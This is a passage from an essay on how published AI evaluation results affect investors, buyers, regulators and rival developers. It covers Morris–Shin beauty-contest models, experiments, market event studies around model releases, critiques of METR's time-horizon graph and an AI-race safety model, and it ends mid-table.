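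Suppose a firm's own trials suggest that the model can take over 10% of its work, while the published score implies 19%. If α is 2.5, the firm's best estimate is 11%. It expects other firms' trials to average 11% too, but those firms have also seen the 19%, so it expects their estimates to average 11.9%. By the same logic, it expects them to expect each other's estimates to average 12.7%. Each further round of expectations is closer to the published 19%. The firm wants to match the others, so it settles on 13%. This isn't a mistake, because 13% maximizes its expected payoff.

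The damage is greater if society cares about the average action, for instance because too much total investment in AI would cause a crash. Private errors cancel out in the average, but the public signal's error remains because everyone shares it. In this example, the average action would be exactly right with no public signal, but its average squared error is 0.044 when α is 2.5. Morris and Shin point out that real private signals often share some of their errors, so the private errors wouldn't cancel out completely.

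Some statistical agencies have had to consider this kind of harm. According to Morris and Shin, Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures seemed to be making financial markets too volatile.

### How inaccurate the public signal has to be

Many readers took the model as an argument for secrecy, especially at central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that it supports openness. A small increase in α does harm only if α is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. This limit is highest when r is 0.75, the value in the table, where it equals β/8. It falls to β/12.5 when r is 0.6 or 0.9. A small increase can therefore do harm only if the public signal has more than eight times the error variance of one person's private signal, which Svensson thought very unlikely for a central bank with a large staff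 of forecasters.

Svensson also found that publishing is better than silence whenever α is above β(2r − 1), which is always less than β. A public signal as precise as each private one is therefore always better than none. Complete silence is rarely possible anyway, because some public information usually exists already. If earlier results had brought α up to 2.5 in the example, any further accuracy would have helped.

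In a reply with the same main title, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these results but noted that the bar for publishing can still be high when people care a lot about matching. If r is 0.95, α has to be at least 90% of β before publishing is better than not publishing. Whether a particular signal is good enough is an empirical question, and the answer differs between settings.

They also gave an example in which the more accurate of two public signals leads to lower welfare. Two people's private signals share part of their error, perhaps because both rely on the same flawed conventional wisdom. A central bank can publish its best estimate, which contains some of the same shared error, or a cruder estimate that doesn't. With r at 0.5 and one plausible size for the shared error, welfare is −0.389 with the best estimate and −0.347 with the cruder one, even though the cruder one has twice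 the variance. Svensson preferred a smaller value for the bank's share of the error, which brings welfare with the best estimate to −0.2. Welfare would be −0.5 with no public signal, so the example is a reason to choose carefully what to publish, not to publish nothing.

AI testing is open to the same problem. If a firm tries out a model on well-known public test questions whose answers have leaked into the training data, the firm's private trials will be too optimistic in the same way as the published score. A smaller published test with new questions might be noisier but more useful.

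### Whether society gains from matching

Morris and Shin assume that matching others has no value for society as a whole. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) shows that much depends on this assumption. Its benchmark is a planner who can tell people how to use their information but can't pool it. The planner would want people to care about matching to some degree, r*. In Morris and Shin's model, r* is zero but the degree to which people actually care, r, is positive, so they try too hard to match.

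Now suppose that firms work better together when they make similar choices, and that one firm's gain from matching doesn't harm the others. Each firm loses (1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² + r(aᵢ − ā)², and r* equals r. Firms behave as before and still give the public signal a third of their weight when α is 2.5. But welfare now rises from −0.050 with no public signal to −0.033, and it reaches −0.010 when α is 20. The extra weight on the public signal increases the firms' shared error, but it also brings their actions closer together, and that benefit now outweighs the harm from the larger error.

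When r* equals r and firms would make the best choices if they knew θ, the group acts like Blackwell's single decision-maker, so more information can't hurt it. Angeletos and Pavan find that public information also helps when r* is greater than r. One example is an investment that becomes more profitable as others invest, as with some new technologies. Each firm ignores the benefit its investment brings to others, so r* is twice r. Firms therefore rely on public news less than they should, even though investment swings with every error in it.

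Angeletos and Pavan also describe a danger that doesn't depend on matching. Suppose each unit of investment earns θ for the investor but costs other people λθ. If λ is above one half, more accurate information about θ, whether public or private, lowers welfare. It helps investors adjust their investment to their own profits, which are a poor guide to what is good for everyone. A test showing how much business an AI model could take from competitors might provide this kind of information.

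### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people overreact to public signals, but usually less than the theory predicts. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) draws on an experiment the two published the year before. Participants played in pairs, and each player guessed an unknown number between 50 and 450. Each player saw a private signal and an equally precise signal that both players shared. Players earned more the closer their guess was to the number and to their partner's guess, and the experimenters varied how much each counted. If players cared only about the number, they should have given the two signals equal weight.

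| Importance of matching (r) | Predicted weight on the shared signal | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

In the last row, only matching counted, so both players could have earned the maximum by always choosing the shared signal. They still gave their private signals about a quarter of the weight.

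Cornand and Heinemann explain the results by how many steps ahead people think. At level 1, a person weights the signals by their accuracy. At level 2, she chooses the best response to people at level 1, so she knows that others have seen the public signal but not that they will overreact to it. Most of the observed weights were close to the level 2 weight or between the weights for levels 1 and 2. If everyone stops at level 2, a more precise public signal always raises welfare, even in Morris and Shin's model. In the earlier example with α at 2.5, people at level 2 would put 19% of their weight on the public signal, and welfare would be −0.047, slightly better than with no public signal.

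This result is fragile. Harm becomes possible again at level 3, and Cornand and Heinemann estimate that even a few people who reason all the way to equilibrium could bring it back if everyone else reasoned at level 1 or higher. When they put the actual mix of strategies into the model, public information still helped, but mainly because many participants used weights that fit no level of reasoning. Professional investors may think further ahead than the participants did. The experiment also left out the part of the game in which one player's gain from matching is another's loss, because the researchers thought the full game would be too demanding. It therefore measured how people weight signals but did not test welfare directly.

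In a later experiment, *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014) varied the accuracy of the public signal and found a different reason to worry. They put 108 participants, mostly students in Lyon, into groups of six. Private signals were always within 10 of the true number, while the public signal was within 5, 10 or 20 of it, depending on the stage. In each round, participants first gave their best estimate of the number, then chose an action that had to match both the number and the rest of the group's actions. The table shows the theoretical weight on the public signal, followed by the observed weight.

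| Largest public error | Best estimate | Action, r = 0.5 | Action, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.10 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.48 | 0.41 / 0.61 |

People gave too little weight to accurate public signals and too much to inaccurate ones, even in their best estimates, where matching others didn't matter. Wanting to match others led them to give the public signal more weight at every level of accuracy, which made the mistake worse for inaccurate signals but partly corrected it for the most accurate one. With the least accurate public signal, a person who always gave it 61% of the weight would have an average squared error of about 55, compared with 33 if they ignored it. With the most accurate public signal, a person who always gave it 86% of the weight would have an error of about 7.

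Svensson's objection therefore holds up well for accurate public signals but less well for inaccurate ones. Cornand and Baeriswyl suggest that it may be better not to publish inaccurate information, and they cite an earlier experiment by Dale and Morgan in which putting too much weight on a poor public signal also did harm. The instructions told participants how the signals differed from stage to stage, so printing a margin of error next to a headline score may not stop people from relying too much on the score.

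### Telling only part of the audience

If people give a result too much weight because they know everyone else has seen it, one remedy is to show it to fewer people. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, conclude that a public body should always release information as precisely as it can, but sometimes not to everyone. If a firm knows that only half of the other firms have seen a score, it has less reason to use the score to predict what they will do.

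In Morris and Shin's model, welfare is highest when a fraction (α + β)/(3rβ) of firms see the score, or all of them if that is more than one. For α = 2.5, β = 20 and r = 0.75, the fraction is one half. Firms that see the score then give it a weight of one sixth, compared with one third when every firm sees it. Welfare is −0.048, compared with −0.067 if every firm sees the score and −0.050 if none does.

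| Public precision (α) | Nobody told | Everyone told | Best share told | Welfare at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.050 | −0.067 | 50% | −0.048 |
| 10 | −0.050 | −0.050 | 67% | −0.042 |
| 20 | −0.050 | −0.034 | 89% | −0.033 |

Partial release can help even when the public signal is as precise as the private ones, so Svensson's objection doesn't rule it out. But the gain over the better of full release and silence is small in the first and last rows, and smaller still if people think only two steps ahead. In that case, it would be best to release the public signal to 87% of people when α is 2.5, and to everyone when the signal is at least as precise as the private ones.

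The model also doesn't allow for leaks, and it treats firms as identical, so in it, who gets the news doesn't matter. But in a market, people who see a result early can profit at the expense of those who don't, as in Hirshleifer's corn example. According to the 2015 paper by Cornand and Heinemann, an alternative with the same effect on welfare in theory is to give everyone information that each reader will interpret a little differently. For an AI evaluation, this could mean publishing a detailed report without a headline number.

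The 2015 paper also discusses a model by James and Lawler in which a government does best to share its information with nobody. The government can respond to the information directly, and its response has exactly the same effect as private action. If it also publishes the information, people rely too little on their private signals, and the total response gets worse. An AI security agency would be in this position if it could fix a flaw everywhere by itself, but not if it needed thousands of firms to install the fix.

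### How publication discourages private testing

A firm that expects to rely on a published score has less reason to pay for its own trials, so publication can make private signals less precise. Economists call this crowding out. The analysis so far has left it out by treating the precision of private signals as fixed. Morris and Shin mentioned the danger, and *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2014) works out when it matters.

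In the simplest case, each unit of private precision costs the same amount, c. This is a natural assumption for repeated testing, because the average of twice as many independent trials is twice as precise. Firms then choose

β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r),

as long as this is not negative. If r is 0.75, each unit of public precision removes four units of private precision. The table takes c to be 0.0025, so that firms choose a β of 20 when there is no public signal. A firm's average payoff is −0.25 times the squared error, minus the cost of its trials.

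| Public precision (α) | Private precision firms choose (β) | Average squared error | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.050 | −0.063 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 0.125 | −0.056 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.200 | −0.050 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.050 | −0.013 |

Publication always makes the firms better off here, because they save more on trials than they lose through worse decisions. Colombo and Femminis proved that this holds in general when the cost per unit is constant, and Ui treats it as one side of a debate with Morris and Shin. But the firms' decisions can become much less accurate. When α is 5, firms stop testing and their average squared error is four times what it was with no public signal. Accuracy recovers only once the public signal is as precise as the abandoned trials. Customers who are affected by the firms' decisions but don't share in the savings could easily be worse off.

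Ui shows that firms themselves can lose if each extra unit of precision costs more than the last. They then save less by cutting back on testing, and the harm from overreacting to the public signal can outweigh those savings. For example, if the cost rises with the square of precision, firms can lose when r is above 0.75 and the public signal is imprecise enough. Extra precision could become more expensive in AI testing if a firm starts with easy checks and then has to build realistic trials of its own work.

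### Which readers of AI results gain from matching

Applying the theory to an audience for an AI evaluation means asking how much its members gain from matching each other's actions, whether society shares that gain, and how much the members know from other sources. The answers differ a good deal between investors, buyers and regulators.

Short-term investors most resemble the people in Morris and Shin's model. Their earnings depend on what others will pay for a share next month, and a trader who guesses this correctly gains largely at other traders' expense. Many also have good private information, so a noisy but famous result, such as the research group METR's graph of the length of software tasks that AI systems can finish, could have too much influence on prices. Someone who plans to hold the shares for 20 years has much less reason to care what others think. Angeletos and Pavan warn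 that deriving a beauty contest from how financial markets work was still an open problem when they wrote, so the model is only a rough guide even for traders.

Buyers often have no reason to choose the same model as others. A law firm that wants a model to summarise its own documents needs to know whether the model does that well, so its r is close to zero. Other buyers gain from choosing a popular model because more people know how to use it and more software works with it. These benefits are mostly shared, so a public score that leads buyers to the same model may be useful even if it exaggerates small differences between models. It is more worrying if managers choose the top-ranked model to avoid being blamed for an unusual choice, since this does little for the firm or its customers.

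*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates 51 groups of buyers who differ in how much they trust leaderboards compared with their own experience. To imitate how developers report results, the simulation publishes only each model's highest score so far on a benchmark. A lucky score therefore stays on the leaderboard even if later scores are lower. All readers of the leaderboard would then share the same error, though anyone who knew about it could partly correct for it. The researchers use the simulation to generate hypotheses, and it provides no evidence of how much weight real buyers give to scores.

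Regulators can gain from matching each other's rules when developers would otherwise face conflicting ones in different countries, and society shares that gain. But a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough should care about the facts, not what other regulators think. Dave and colleagues assume that regulators can't observe a model's capabilities directly and have to rely on public scores, incident reports and the media. If so, their private information is imprecise, and Morris and Shin's model implies that they benefit from almost any accurate public signal. The same is true of small firms that can't afford their own trials.

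A headline score can therefore help one audience and mislead another. Its precision also depends on what the reader wants to know. A benchmark with thousands of questions may measure very precisely how well a model answers those questions, but still be a poor guide to how much work the model could do at a particular firm. If a firm has only tried a few prompts, the score is probably still a better guide than its own trial. A firm that has spent months testing the model on its own work may know far more than it could learn from the score, and has the most to lose by doing what everyone else does.

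## How investors and officials have reacted to published AI results

Investors and officials have reacted to enough AI announcements to allow a rough test of the theory. Some results deserve a strong reaction, so a strong reaction alone doesn't show that people gave a result too much weight. Better evidence of overreaction would be prices that later reverse, losses at firms the news doesn't concern, or readers who ignore the caveats published with a result.

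Reversal is the sign that best fits the Morris–Shin model, since errors in a public signal come to light as people learn the facts, but it is very hard to detect in a single case. Suppose a result justifies a 4% fall in a share price and traders push the price down by 10%. The price should later rise by 6% or 7%. But if it normally moves by about 2% a day, other factors will typically move it by about 15% over 60 trading days. The average recovery would stand out from this noise only with more than 20 similar and independent cases.

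### The Claude Mythos Preview episode

In the best-known recent case, shares in cybersecurity companies fell in March 2026 after word leaked of Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model. A model that finds software flaws cheaply could replace part of what these companies sell, but if it also led to a wave of new attacks, demand for protection would rise. Investors could therefore have been making a reasonable guess about competition. The fall would count as an overreaction only if it reversed as investors learned more about the model.

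The leak also shows that Anthropic couldn't rely on secrecy as an alternative to publication, since it could stay silent itself but couldn't ensure that others would. When news leaks, the first people to hear can trade on it before everyone else, and people with systems to defend learn of a danger before anyone has arranged help for them. A planned announcement can avoid both problems.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Engineers with no formal security training had asked it to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. The model could also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for these tasks, and attributed the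 ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Anthropic published these findings with several examples but withheld the model, Mythos, from the public. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, and less than 1% of them had been repaired, so a complete list would have helped attackers. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 40 organisations that build or run critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed.

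On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the country's largest banks. They called the meeting at short notice to make sure the banks knew about the risks and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Three days later the Bank of Canada met Canadian banks about the same risks, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to delay public release until officials had "figured everything out".

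Anthropic's findings were relevant to the banks that the meetings concerned, even though none of its published examples involved a financial institution specifically. Banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, and in one example, a malicious website could read a visitor's data from another site, such as the visitor's bank. Many banks also depend on decades-old software. The security researcher Costin Raiu said a model like Mythos would have a "field day" with it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026).

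Defenders acted on the warning. By April 17, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were among the institutions testing the model, and the White House was encouraging banks to check their own systems with it. Sullivan & Cromwell advised other companies to install fixes faster, check their suppliers' security, limit access to their systems and get better at detecting attacks. None of these measures was new, and they would have been sensible even if Anthropic had exaggerated. Project Glasswing's 40 partners could write fixes, but many more firms had to be ready to install them, and the public announcement alerted those firms.

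David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, was sceptical and said that Anthropic was skilled at "scaring people" alongside its product launches. Anthropic had a commercial interest in claiming that its model was exceptionally powerful. The partner banks could test that claim on the model itself, while most investors had to decide whether to believe Anthropic. Officials were better placed than investors to judge the claim because Anthropic had briefed them before the limited release. Their reaction seems more justified than excessive, since precautions were a small burden compared with the harm from a successful attack on a major bank. They also had little time to act. Industry sources told the BBC that another American company could soon release a similar model without the same safeguards.

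### Two Chinese models and two different market falls

Economists measure such reactions with event studies, which track prices in a short window around an announcement. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the market reactions to two Chinese models that performed close to the best American ones at release. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies had the largest losses.

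| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | January 20, 2025 | July 16, 2026 |
| Window | January 24–27, 2025 | July 15–17, 2026 |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

Investors seem to have treated Kimi K3 as ordinary news about competition. Until then, Zhipu AI had offered the highest-scoring model with downloadable weights, and MiniMax sold a similar product. Both lost their advantage to a direct rival. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop AI models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and their shares moved much less. Investors acting only out of fear would have been less likely to distinguish between the two groups.

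Investors are more likely to have overreacted to DeepSeek R1. It matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also said that training the underlying model cost about $5.6 million. Investors concluded that AI companies might need far fewer chips than expected, and Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, lost 17% of its value. The training figure came from DeepSeek and left out the cost of earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned it.

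Demand for chips then kept growing. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens at the time of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. The fear of January 2025 looks wrong in hindsight, but investors could not have known how much use would grow, so their forecast may still have been reasonable.

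The timing is also ambiguous. R1's scores were public on January 20, but most of the fall came between January 24 and 27, after outside analyses and figures on its popularity had circulated. In a beauty contest, traders might wait to sell until they expect others to sell. They might also have needed a few days to check whether DeepSeek's claims were true.

Taboga warns against treating either set of returns as the effect of the release. Companies were reporting their earnings in both windows, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. This other news may have made the falls larger or smaller. The effect of the test scores is also hard to separate from that of the new product released with them. Without published scores, Zhipu AI would still have faced a new rival, and customers would soon have found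 out how good it was.

### Shares and bonds around many releases

Studying many releases together reduces the influence of other news. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used OpenRouter data from January 2024 to April 2026 to build a weekly measure of growth in AI use. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices had moved with this measure. Over five days around releases from leading developers, shares of the highest-ranked companies outperformed those of the lowest-ranked by 1.7%. The gap fell to 0.9%, with weaker evidence, after the researchers adjusted for standard influences on returns such as company size and recent performance.

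The most exposed companies outperformed the others by 0.34% a week outside the release weeks, compared with 0.60% over the whole period. If the release-week gains had been overreactions, these companies should have done worse than the others afterwards. The results fit a gradual rise in expectations about AI better than a series of excessive jumps. But the sample comes from a period of rapid growth in AI, so it can't show whether the general optimism was excessive.

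Andrews and Farboodi found in 2025 that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI releases, most of them of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The estimated declines around releases in 2023 and 2024 added up to 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged about 4.25%. This is puzzling because, in theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, since both prospects reduce the reason to save. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the study to 47 releases, 23 of them open models that anyone could download.

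Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one, measured from 15 trading days before the release to 15 days after it. Across all releases, the change was roughly zero. The reaction did not vary meaningfully with a model's score on a popular leaderboard or with its distance from the best model at the time. If investors were giving too much weight to published scores, higher scores should have moved bonds more, so these results provide little evidence of overreaction. The windows are also long enough to include much other economic news, and Björkegren leaves open the possibility that release dates happened to coincide with unrelated market movements.

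### What happened when Anthropic promoted software for old code

In early 2026 Anthropic promoted its models as a way to modernise old business software, including programs in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks still use. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) examined the effect on 31 companies. Eight sold services connected with old software, 16 were banks, insurers and other financial firms that used it, and seven were software or infrastructure companies used for comparison. The table shows average returns relative to the comparison group, from the trading day before each date to the day after it.

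| Date | Event | Service providers | Financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Anthropic webinar on service delivery | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| February 24 | Reports of the market's reaction to Anthropic's COBOL claims | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| March 5 | Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The service providers' losses in February are consistent with ordinary competition, because cheaper modernisation would take business from them. The financial firms' losses are harder to explain, because banks and insurers pay for modernisation and should have gained from a cheaper way to do it. Gong suggests that by March investors were thinking about the cost of reorganising work around the new tools. The losses may instead come from the method, which compares banks with only seven technology companies, so any news that helped technology shares more than bank shares would look like a loss caused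 by AI.

Nearly all of the February fall came on February 23, when CNBC covered Anthropic's claims. Over the next two days, the service providers lost only 0.9% more and the financial firms gained 0.3%. In August 2025, Anthropic had already held a webinar about modernising old financial software. A large fall when a wider audience learns what specialists already knew would fit the theory of overreaction to public news, although Anthropic's tools had probably improved since the webinar. There was no sign of a quick recovery, and losses over the seven-day window centred on February 24 were larger, at 7.6% and 4.8%.

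This is still weak evidence. Gong calls the study exploratory and focused on the February date partly because it showed the clearest difference between the groups. Choosing an event for its strong reaction makes reactions in general look stronger than they are.

### How to read METR's time-horizon graph

Share prices can show that investors reacted to something, but rarely which number they reacted to. One published result, METR's plot of the "time horizon" of leading AI models, is famous enough to study by itself. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

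METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI model six times on every task, then fits a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ],

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 2 hours. The choice of success rate therefore makes a large difference to the headline.

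The values have risen quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes that December, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements in November. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in *The Information*. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase every year.

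The error ranges are very wide. METR (2026) gave a 95% range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and the researcher who wrote the explanation had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Opus 4.6 the range was 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ranges overlap a good deal, but comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added much longer tasks.

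Choices in the analysis also affect the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had less effect on older models, so it had also made progress look faster than it was.

METR warns against several common readings of the graph. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a time horizon of two hours does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. It also does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, because most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The people METR times are new to each task and would probably be faster if they knew the project well. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

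The November measurements included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article cites *MIT Technology Review*'s view that people often misinterpreted the original graph because its measures were complex. That matches one sign of overreaction, but nobody has measured how many investors ignored the caveats or how much money they moved as a result.

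Critics have found other problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks were of the lengths that mattered most for the models it discusses, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of those tasks tested skills that developers were already working hard to improve.

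*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the broadest criticism. It compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates were about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios drop to 33 and 41. The extrapolations use a separate index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The rest fits METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and is a serious problem for anyone using the graph to forecast how much work AI will take over.

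Discounting the graph can also lead to mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she judged that this was much too low. She did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because METR had few long tasks and had only guessed how long some of them would take a person. But she still raised her forecast, and later measurements support this. A very noisy result can justify a large reaction if people's earlier estimates were even worse.

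### Whether the graph attracts money to AI development

Some people who worry about AI safety object to the graph even when readers understand it correctly. They argue that investors who see a simple upward curve will expect AI to do more valuable work soon and put more money into companies that build it, making AI capable faster than researchers can learn to make it safe. The venture-capital firm Sequoia cited METR's trend in *2026: This is AGI*, a January 2026 essay that encouraged founders to build products around AI agents that can work on long tasks. This shows that investors use the graph to make their case, but not that it changed where they put their money, since Sequoia could also see how well AI products were selling.

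AI companies treat some information about capabilities as useful to their competitors. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Newsroom America reports that the study estimated a possible twofold speed-up from AI, which led to fears that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Readers therefore received an alarming number without most of the evidence they needed to judge it. Naam called the redactions irresponsible, but they do suggest a useful distinction between methods that make research faster, which competitors can copy, and measurements of the speed-up, which they can't.

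One reply to the objection is that governments also use METR's graph, and need it more than investors do, because investors can also study a company's sales and talk to its customers. If METR stopped publishing, developers and their investors would still know a good deal about AI progress, and officials' knowledge would fall further behind theirs.

Paul Christiano made a more general case for publication in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), arguing that sharing information about what AI agents can do makes society safer even if it increases investment. At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, so he was defending his own organisation's work. He held this view partly because agents built from language models do much of their work in readable steps, which he argued makes them easier to oversee than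 some alternatives. He also argued that holding back investment now could lead to a more sudden jump later, when developers discovered how much existing models could already do.

For example, suppose annual spending on agents will reach 16 units in the fifth year whatever anyone publishes. With good public information, it might double every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. With little information, it might stay at 1 for four years and then jump to 16. Secrecy would reduce total spending over the five years from 31 to 20, but officials and safety researchers would then have to cope with a sixteenfold increase in one year. The argument depends on spending catching up, because if secrecy kept it at 1 permanently, there would be no jump, and publication would have made AI advance faster.

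Christiano's argument that publication helps prevent a sudden jump in investment later was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because developers have already discovered agents. Borri and colleagues found that agents' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026. The objection to METR's graph has also become weaker, since investors no longer need METR to tell them that agents are worth paying for.

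## What happens when racing developers learn each other's capabilities

Rival developers read evaluation results, as do investors, buyers and officials, and the developers' reaction could be the most dangerous. A developer that learns it is nearly level with a rival may cut corners on safety to get ahead. But it may instead learn that its lead is large enough to let it be careful, or that it is too far behind for cutting corners to help. Publication can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, and this section uses models to examine when each happens.

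### A race in which safety costs speed

The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

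Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team could overtake a fully careful leader this way, but if μ is 10, most gaps are too wide to close.

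With two teams, each is equally likely to win, so each team's expected payoff is (1 − e/2) times the chance of avoiding disaster. Anything that makes disaster more likely therefore lowers both teams' expected payoffs and endangers everyone else.

### How much safety the winner chooses

Suppose first that there are two teams and that neither knows any capability, including its own. They choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. But half the time it would have won anyway, and it now runs an extra risk of ε for nothing. The gain, εes/μ, equals the loss, ε/2, when

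s = μ/(2e),

or both teams choose s = 1 if the formula gives more than that.

Next, suppose each team knows only its own capability, x. The stronger team wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ. If it lowers its safety by ε, it also overtakes rivals that are slightly stronger. How many it overtakes depends on how fast scores rise with capability, which is 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the slope of the safety rule. The gain is εes/[μ(1 − s′)] and the loss is εx/μ. They are equal when es = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

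s = x/(1 + e),

again with a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they are more likely to win and have to live with the AI they build.

Finally, suppose everyone knows every capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the other team can catch up only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. It would then get s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s, which is an improvement only if es is greater than Δ. The leader therefore chooses

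s = Δ/e,

or 1 if that is smaller. This is the highest level of safety at which its rival has no reason to overtake it.

The disaster risk is one minus the winner's average safety. The table gives it for two different races.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk if e = 1, μ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
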